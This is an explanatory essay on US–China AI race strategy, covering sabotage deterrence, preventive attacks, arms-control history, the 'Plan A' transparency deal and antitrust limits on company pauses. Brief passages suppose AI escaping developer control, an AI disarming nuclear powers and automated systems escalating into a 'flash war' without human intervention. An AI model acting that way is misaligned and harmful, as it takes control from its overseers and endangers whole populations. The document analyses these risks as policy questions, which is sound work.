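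They also question whether the threat would deter anyone. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or a rival destroys it. If sabotage works 90 percent of the time, a state that carries on still has a 10 percent chance of success, which it would lose by stopping. To change that calculation, the attacker would have to threaten something worse than the loss of the project, which means escalating towards war.

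Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat would be useful even against a determined rival. The rival would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They add that the supply chains for the best AI hardware are fragile enough for a powerful state to block them for months or years.

The attacker has to worry about retaliation too. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja say that sabotage can deter even if the victim can't identify the attacker. That may be true of a spoiled training run, but not of a missile strike. The risk of war is lowest with the attacks that are least likely to stop a project.

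Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, later put rough probabilities on the argument, taking the United States as the leader:

- He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence.
- If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would attack seriously enough to delay American AI by at least six months.
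- If it did, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down.

Multiplying the three gives about 25 percent. The same figures imply a 17 percent chance that China would attack and the United States would not back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). These are one analyst's guesses, but they show that someone can find the theory fairly plausible and still expect a considerable risk of escalation.

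### Two attacks that the United States decided against

After 1945 the United States was the only nuclear power, and some people wanted it to attack before the Soviet Union could catch up. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that they included the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a staunch pacifist. The Truman administration rejected the idea. In April 1950, eight months after the first Soviet test, the strategy paper NSC-68 advised against a preventive attack. It said that American atomic bombs could do great damage but probably would not make the Soviet Union surrender, and that Soviet forces could still take over most of Europe and Asia. Later that year General Orvil Anderson told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week, and the Air Force suspended him.

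The United States faced a similar choice over China. In July 1963 President Kennedy instructed his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese nuclear programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. A 1964 State Department study concluded that an attack would probably delay China by only a few years, and that the United States could not be sure it had found every important plant. On 15 September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. China tested one on 16 October, although American intelligence had thought in August that a test was unlikely before the end of the year.

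Officials held back because they expected an attack to achieve too little and had incomplete information about the target, and the objections to MAIM are similar. But the United States was far ahead of both rivals, and it could keep its own nuclear deterrent after they had theirs. Neither case shows what a government would do if it expected a rival to make its deterrent useless.

Hendrycks and Khoja prefer to compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That is a better example of a state carrying out such a threat, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

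### How likely is a preventive attack on AI?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash at RAND, presents a framework of the conditions that make preventive war more or less likely. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, applies the framework to three scenarios and finds the probability of war low in absolute terms. An attack seems more likely when a state wants to preserve its own monopoly on artificial general intelligence than when it wants to prevent a rival from gaining one.

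Whether near-tied powers would attack one another depends in large part on what their leaders believe about AI, as the newsletter Import AI points out. This is awkward for people who want governments to take powerful AI seriously, because a leader who accepts their argument has more reason to consider an attack.

Rendall and colleagues add that a preventive war might not eliminate a rival's AI programme. They also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. That reason for restraint would disappear if an intelligence explosion became evident. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so they also worry that an AI race could make a crisis there more likely to become a war.

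Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman describe a "Manhattan trap" in which a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. If superintelligence would let one country dominate the rest, each country has a strong reason to build it first, but its rivals have an equally strong reason to stop it, which makes the race dangerous. The argument is weaker if only one government believes superintelligence would bring such dominance. Mazarr says most reports on Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition, with no approaching moment of strategic defeat.

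The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage takes a more worried view in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). The superpowers took years to develop the ideas, diplomacy and military contacts that helped them avoid nuclear war. AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months, before governments have time to do the same.

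Data centres are already military targets. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States. Iran was already at war, so the attacks are little evidence that a state would start one to stop AI research, but they make such strikes easier to imagine.

### What a near-tie changes

A small gap removes some of the motive for an attack. Delaney argues that the difference in capability matters more than who arrives first, so China would be unlikely to lose its power if its AI stayed nearly as good as America's. If China expected to catch up quickly, it would not need to attack. A small gap would also give the leader little time to attack to preserve a monopoly. If the follower were three weeks behind, the leader would have to plan and carry out its attack in that time.

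A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay defends MAIM but agrees that states would have less reason to attack if they were confident that the gap would stay small. The commenter notes that accelerating research would undermine that confidence, because each side could fear that the other would pull ahead within weeks.

Sabotage would also be more useful in a near-tie, because a short delay could change who leads. Suppose an attack delays the leader by four months. A leader that was 12 months ahead would still lead by eight, but if it was only one month ahead, the attacker would now lead by three. The objection that sabotage only causes delays is therefore much weaker when the race is close.

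The victim would then have the same reason to strike back. If it also caused a four-month delay, the original order would return and both projects would finish four months later. Abecassis has often seen something like this in tabletop exercises, where the United States and China sabotage each other covertly and both continue more slowly. He has not seen a game in which sabotage halted AI development.

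An exchange of sabotage could be less dangerous than a nuclear one. A successful nuclear first strike would destroy the other side's weapons, but damaging a data centre doesn't stop a rival's hackers from responding, so neither side would have to attack first to keep its ability to retaliate. But one side could mistake sabotage for the start of a larger attack, or respond with something more destructive.

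A near-tie among American companies would make sabotage harder for China, which would have to delay all the leading companies to hold back the United States. If China had an 80 percent chance of delaying each of three companies, and the results were independent, it would delay all three only about 51 percent of the time. The American government could also give the undamaged companies more computing power. China would be easier to hold back if only one of its developers were close to the threshold.

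The follower could also try to stay level by stealing the leader's model. Theft would narrow the gap without damaging the leader's data centres, so it may be less likely to provoke a military response. But a follower with far fewer chips could still fall behind while running the same model.

### What a stable balance would need

The most important condition is whether both sides' nuclear deterrents survive. LawAI argues that the winner of an AI race will not rule the world if they do. If they don't, countries will take large risks to keep their ability to threaten a nuclear strike, whoever wins.

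In another chapter of the Perry World House volume, Fearon argues that nuclear deterrents would survive. He considers several ways an advanced AI might disarm a nuclear power. If it could hack the weapons' control systems, the defender could disconnect them from outside networks. The defender could respond to a near-perfect missile defence by smuggling small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities, much as criminals smuggle drugs.

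He also thinks there are limits to what any intelligence could do. An AI couldn't predict the plan of a general who chooses it by tossing a coin in private, because it wouldn't have the necessary information. An attempt to destroy every weapon at once would depend on a huge number of things going right, and nobody could rehearse it properly. Even a brilliant weapon design would require factories, supplies and thousands of decisions by people with conflicting aims.

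Suppose a country has 500 warheads, and an attack has a 99 percent chance of disabling each one. If the results are independent, the chance of disabling all of them is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent, and on average five would survive. The 0.7 percent figure depends on independence, because one flaw in a shared control system could disable hundreds of warheads together.

Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They compare people guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon's argument is persuasive for an AI with a lead of a few weeks, which would have had little time to build anything, but less so for one that had been far ahead for years. Some of his countermeasures would also be dangerous, especially nuclear devices hidden in cities. Leaders who wrongly feared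 a disarming strike might still be quick to use their weapons in a crisis.

Defence would also have to keep pace with attack, especially in computer security, so that neither side expected to gain much by moving first. Brundage also warns of a "flash war", in which automated military systems respond to one another too quickly for people to intervene. Two equally capable militaries could end up in such a war even if neither wanted to attack.

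Experts disagree about whether to protect AI projects from attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors want them to stay vulnerable. Mazarr would disperse, hide and harden American AI infrastructure so that nobody could expect to cripple it, and would have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's projects. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours greater resilience.

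Which approach is safer depends largely on whether Fearon is right that nuclear deterrents would survive. If so, a well-protected data centre doesn't threaten anyone's existence, and protecting it removes a temptation to attack. If not, protection could let its owner pursue domination without fear of interruption. Fortifying a data centre could also add years to its construction, so a state that began only when the race looked close would probably finish too late, and might alarm its rival in the meantime.

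Finally, each side would need a reasonably accurate view of the other's progress. That would prevent attacks based on false alarms, although a state could also learn that it really was falling behind. Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM might want American developers to stop short of the strongest security, so that China could see what they were doing. But weaker security would make it easier for China to steal or sabotage the developers' models, and for criminals to break into their systems.

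## Does parity make agreements on restraint easier?

Near-tied rivals could agree to slow down together instead of relying on threats of attack. Supporters of such agreements disagree about when to seek one. Some think a near-tie is the best time, because equals can accept equal limits while a leader will not give up its lead. Others think the US should get well ahead first, because a leader has more to bargain with and more time to negotiate.

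Anthropic takes the second view in its May 2026 essay *2028*. It supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety but says the talks are most likely to be productive when the US has "a large capabilities advantage". It hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic also considers a lead necessary for getting favourable terms from authoritarian states, which is different from claiming that a lead makes a deal more likely.

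### What each side would accept

A simple model separates the two claims. Suppose the winner of a race gets a prize worth 1 and the loser gets nothing, but racing has a 20 percent chance (q = 0.2) of ending in a disaster that leaves both with nothing. An agreement avoids the disaster and divides the prize. If a state thinks its chance of winning a race that doesn't end in disaster is p, racing is worth p(1 − q) to it, and it will reject any smaller share.

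Two equally placed developers who each put their chance of winning, p, at 50 percent value racing at 0.4, so both would accept an even split, which is worth 0.5 to each. A leader with a 75 percent chance values racing at 0.6 and would reject an even split. The follower values racing at only 0.2, so both would accept any division that gave the leader between 0.6 and 0.8. A lead therefore gets the leader better terms and need not prevent a deal, but the leader would reject equal limits if it put its chance above 62.5 percent.

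A near-tie has its own problem, which is that both sides may expect to win. If each thinks it has a 75 percent chance, each will demand at least 0.6, and no division can satisfy both. If p₁ and p₂ are the two sides' estimates, a deal is possible only when:

(p₁ + p₂)(1 − q) ≤ 1

If both governments think racing carries a 20 percent risk of disaster, a deal is possible as long as their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to no more than 125 percent. If they think the risk is only 2 percent, the limit falls to about 102 percent, so even slight overconfidence would prevent a deal. Their view of the danger may therefore matter more than the size of either side's lead. A clear lead could help, because both sides would be less likely to expect victory. But the model assumes that both will keep their promises, and in practice each would want to check that the other was complying.

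### Four historical cases

Governments have tried to limit arms races from very different starting positions.

| Proposal or treaty | Balance | Main terms | How the parties would check | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | American monopoly on atomic bombs | An international authority would control all dangerous atomic work; the US would then give up its bombs | Inspectors with wide access, and no veto over punishments | Never took effect |
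| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | US and Britain roughly level, Japan behind | Battleship tonnage in the ratio 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy; a ten-year halt to most battleship building | No inspectors; exchanges of information, naval attachés and spying | Until the end of 1936 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | US well ahead, with roughly 28,000 warheads to about 4,000 | No nuclear tests in the air, in space or under water | Each side's own sensors | Still in force |
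| SALT I, 1972 | Rough parity between the US and the Soviet Union | A five-year freeze on missile launchers, and a separate treaty limiting missile defences | Satellites, and a promise not to hide launchers from them | The freeze expired in 1977; the US left the missile-defence treaty in 2002 |

The Baruch Plan is the hardest case for the view that a leader has the leverage. The US would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and give up its own programme. Moscow wanted the US to destroy its bombs first. The Soviet Union was also about three years from testing a bomb, so it could wait out the American monopoly, and a leader has little leverage over a follower that expects to catch up soon.

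In 1921 the US could have outbuilt every other navy, but Congress did not want to pay for it. Charles Evans Hughes, the secretary of state, opened the Washington conference by offering to scrap 30 American battleships and battlecruisers, many of them still under construction. Japan wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage, but American codebreakers learned from its telegrams that it would settle for 60 percent. Japan accepted 60 percent after the US and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications in much of the western Pacific. It later demanded equality, and in 1934 it gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

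The test ban shows that a leader may accept limits if they protect its lead. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told the Senate that the treaty would prolong American superiority, because the US had more experience of testing underground, which the treaty still allowed. The two sides had failed to agree on a complete ban because the US wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and Moscow would allow no more than three.

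SALT I is the best example of an agreement between equals, but it did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, an area where the two sides were unequal. Only the US then had missiles with several independently aimed warheads. The Soviet Union deployed its own from 1975. Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated parts of the agreement as national security adviser, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about what such missiles would mean.

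Four famous cases are too few to establish a rule, but they count against the idea that a deal requires parity. All three treaties that took effect left a contentious area unregulated (smaller warships, underground tests or multiple warheads), and each side could check the main terms without sending inspectors into the other's territory. Negotiations could also be slow. The SALT I talks took two and a half years, longer than even the 24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for.

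### Inspections can reveal too much

Satellites can't show how much of a data centre's research is automated, so an agreement to slow automated research would need closer inspection than SALT I did.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that inspection is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspectors have to see enough to reassure the other side, but what they see may also help that side attack. If one state needs to see more than the other can safely show, they can't reach an agreement, even one that would benefit both. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. Iraq had some reason to fear inspection, because American intelligence used the UN inspections of the 1990s to eavesdrop on Iraqi security services.

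For AI, the dangers of inspection are copying and sabotage. To confirm that a data centre is not running automated research, an inspector might need to see the code and experiment records, which a rival would most like to copy. A leader would give away more than it learned. Near-equals have less to lose, so parity makes copying less of an obstacle to an agreement. But an inspection could also reveal weaknesses in a data centre's security, which would be as useful to a saboteur in a close race as in one with a clear leader.

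Counting chips gives away fewer secrets, but a government can only declare the chips it knows about. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo warns that smuggling could ruin a deal both sides wanted. If Beijing did not know where its companies' smuggled chips were, it could not prove it had no secret project. He favors either enforcing the American export controls properly or repealing them. Strict enforcement, which Anthropic wants for the sake of a lead, could also make a later agreement easier to check.

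### How Plan A would work

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A* and published in July 2026, deals with the copying problem by having both countries publish their research secrets. It is a recommendation, not a forecast. In the story, the US and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The blogger hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, gives the order of events:

1. Each country declares its computing infrastructure.
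2. The whole world pauses new training runs.
3. Governments negotiate for a long time.
4. Companies resume training under "total research transparency".

Under the last step, all new research and training take place in open data centres. Inspectors from the US, China and other countries work in each one, and the public can see the methods companies use to train their models, but not the models' weights. Data centres that serve customers stay private, but slow connections between their chips make them very inefficient for training.

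The two governments also take joint control of the supply of new chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, the planners think governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing AI chips. They calculate that a secret project using the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive strategic advantage.

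Governments prohibit rapid, automated intelligence explosions but let AI improve up to a limit, which both countries raise at the same rate. They stop for several years in the mid-2030s, when AI systems match the best human experts. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, wants development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year", as quoted in Axios' *First look* (2026).

Parity helps keep in place a deal under which AI companies publish their methods. China has a reason to join because it is behind, so an enforced tie would be better for it than losing a race. Once companies publish their methods, others can catch up, and several companies in several countries reach similar levels. No government then has to fear that a rival is about to leave it powerless, which removes a motive for war. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the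 plan as essentially an arms control deal that lets both countries take their time without worrying that the other is racing ahead.

Governments would have to work to maintain that parity. Alexander gives the example of an American economy growing by 150 percent a year and a Chinese one growing by 100 percent. After ten years the American economy would have grown about nine times as much, so in the plan both countries limit their growth.

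The last part of Kokotajlo's plan is reversibility, meaning that each country could destroy the other's new data centres if the deal collapsed. Computing power would keep growing during the slowdown, so a race that restarted later would otherwise go much faster. The chips could be designed to stop working unless the rival country kept sending them a code. The US could also build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where each could seize the other's without bombing its rival's home territory. The longer the deal lasted, the more both economies would lose if either country broke it.

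### Could both capitals accept it?

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the newsletter writer Friedman objects that the terms most attractive to China are also the most likely to make the deal unacceptable in Washington. Those terms would give China American algorithms, time to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. But if the deal preserved a decisive American advantage, Beijing would see it as "technologically enforced containment". He adds that inspections can show whether a country is complying without giving it a reason to continue once its leaders or the balance of power change.

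Kokotajlo acknowledges that sharing algorithms would be "a serious concession to China", but he argues that the US would keep its lead in computing power and that negotiators could change the terms until both sides were satisfied. He also thinks Americans have their own reasons to want a deal. Developers might lose control of their AI, a president or chief executive might use it to take power at home, and frightened rivals might start a world war.

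In the simple model above, every concession to one side is a loss for the other, but a deal is possible because both gain from avoiding a disaster. Friedman's objection is therefore strongest if American leaders think racing is fairly safe. Even if they think it is dangerous, they might not accept how much the plan would strengthen China. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* gives the planners' figures, in which the US share of the world's computing power would fall from 80 percent before the deal to 35 percent in 2040, while China's would rise from 8 percent to 20 percent. The US lead would shrink from ten to one to less than two to one.

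Kokotajlo also argues that governments can change their minds quickly. The Trump administration had opposed almost all AI regulation, but in June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw models. His group has run about 100 war games, and in many of them the US and China agree to shut down AI development, though usually too late. This is some evidence that a frightened government would act, but it doesn't show that it would share its country's best research with a rival.

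Beijing might refuse too. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a critique on LessWrong, notes that China already leads in many areas, including batteries, industrial robots and electricity generation, and may not believe that a lag of some months in AI will ruin it. One of the plan's authors replied that if China did catch up, the US would have more reason to want a deal, because the side that is falling behind usually wants one more. But both sides have to want an agreement at the same time, which seems most likely when the race is close and neither is confident of winning.

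Kokotajlo thinks the US is probably less likely than its rival to want a deal, because it is ahead. According to 80,000 Hours, the authors give Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20 percent chance. Friedman cites 3 to 15 percent, and adds that the authors put the chance of the deal collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at about 48 percent. If the risk were the same every year, that would be about 6 percent a year.

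### If the deal broke down

Forethought compares the growing stock of chips to dry tinder. In the plan, the world's computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Forethought uses the planners' estimate that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. At that rate, an explosion that would take a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and about 14 hours in 2040. On the Lawfare podcast in August, Kokotajlo guessed that a tenfold increase would make it only about three times faster, which would give about six weeks in 2033 and four or five days in 2040.

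At those speeds, parity would give little protection if an agreement broke down. A follower only two days behind could begin its own intelligence explosion after the leader had finished. More companies and countries would also be able to start one, so each government would have more rivals to watch.

Forethought doubts that governments would destroy the data centres. The fear of retaliation that prevents attacks in a nuclear stand-off would here discourage the victim of a violation from enforcing the deal, because if China destroyed American data centres, it would lose its own. To stop the US from rebuilding quickly, China might also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up much of the economy. Destruction would also leave China relatively weaker, because the countries keep some chips in protected storage, and the US would again have ten times as much computing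 power as China.

Smaller disputes could also weaken the deal. SALT I set up a joint commission where each side could question the other's compliance, but Plan A has no comparable procedure, as the LessWrong critique points out. The author who replied said the group was open to a better structure, but thought even this loose arrangement would be better than the present situation. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement imagines an Indian company leaving important details out of a published method. By the time American officials raise the matter, European and American companies have probably copied the method, and nobody wants a diplomatic fight over it.

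Some experts would start with smaller steps. Friedman suggests crisis hotlines, joint tests for specific catastrophic abilities and limited access to declared civilian data centres. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers a grand bargain neither realistic nor desirable and recommends limiting talks to the most extreme risks. It thinks such talks are more feasible than before because China now takes these risks more seriously. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, has developed its own tests for them, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the lab's results were similar to Anthropic's. Talks on extreme risks don't require either country to give up a lead, but they wouldn't stop a race to automate research.

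### Pauses between companies

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-minded project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. The promise suits a race with a clear leader. If OpenAI and Anthropic were both a few months from success, OpenAI could reasonably say that nobody was ahead of it.

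A joint pause might be easier for near-tied companies to agree on, because each would give up about the same amount and none would have to give up a long lead. Kokotajlo says on Lawfare that about 1,000 AI company employees signed a petition in the summer of 2026 asking that the government be able to slow development and coordinate the slowdown with other countries. He says OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed it.

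But a near-tie would also make a pause harder to keep, because a small amount of cheating could change who was ahead. Suppose two companies are two weeks apart and agree to stop for six months. If the follower secretly continued at 10 percent of its normal pace, it would gain about 18 days and take the lead. If it had started six months behind, the same cheating would still leave it more than five months behind. Near-tied companies would therefore need much closer monitoring. Even honest ones might still suspect each other, since safety research can also make a model more capable.

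American law is another obstacle. Agreements between competitors to limit what they produce are usually illegal, and in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that price competition would endanger public safety. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The subscribers will probably have to prove an actual agreement, because companies may independently reach the same view. Even so, the suit could discourage executives from discussing a pause.

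Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow talks about safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work need not wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce then asked antitrust experts about the issue for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for companies to share test results or security warnings, but they would probably want firmer legal protection before agreeing to limit their research.

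The government could avoid much of this problem by setting the limits itself. So far it has preferred voluntary commitments. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Reuters reported in December that they had until the end of the month to do so. These measures don't limit the speed of research, but the auditors could later help check whether companies were complying with a limit, if they had enough access and used the same methods at every company.

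Kokotajlo now wishes that Plan A had begun with American regulation. He told 80,000 Hours that the government could require companies to use no more than 20 percent of their computing power for research and training, and the rest for customers. He guesses that they now use about half for research and training, and that the rule would slow progress by 25 to 50 percent. The rule would apply equally to every company, so none would have to trust its rivals to hold back. Officials could also check compliance fairly easily, because they would only need to know what kind of work the chips were doing.

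Such a rule would not bind Chinese developers, but Kokotajlo expects it to slow them too, because they copy so much from American ones. In Gan's scenario, a follower takes a year to make up a six-month lag behind a halted leader, which gives this some support. American developers might therefore lose only part of their lead in a short pause, but a long one would still need China's agreement.
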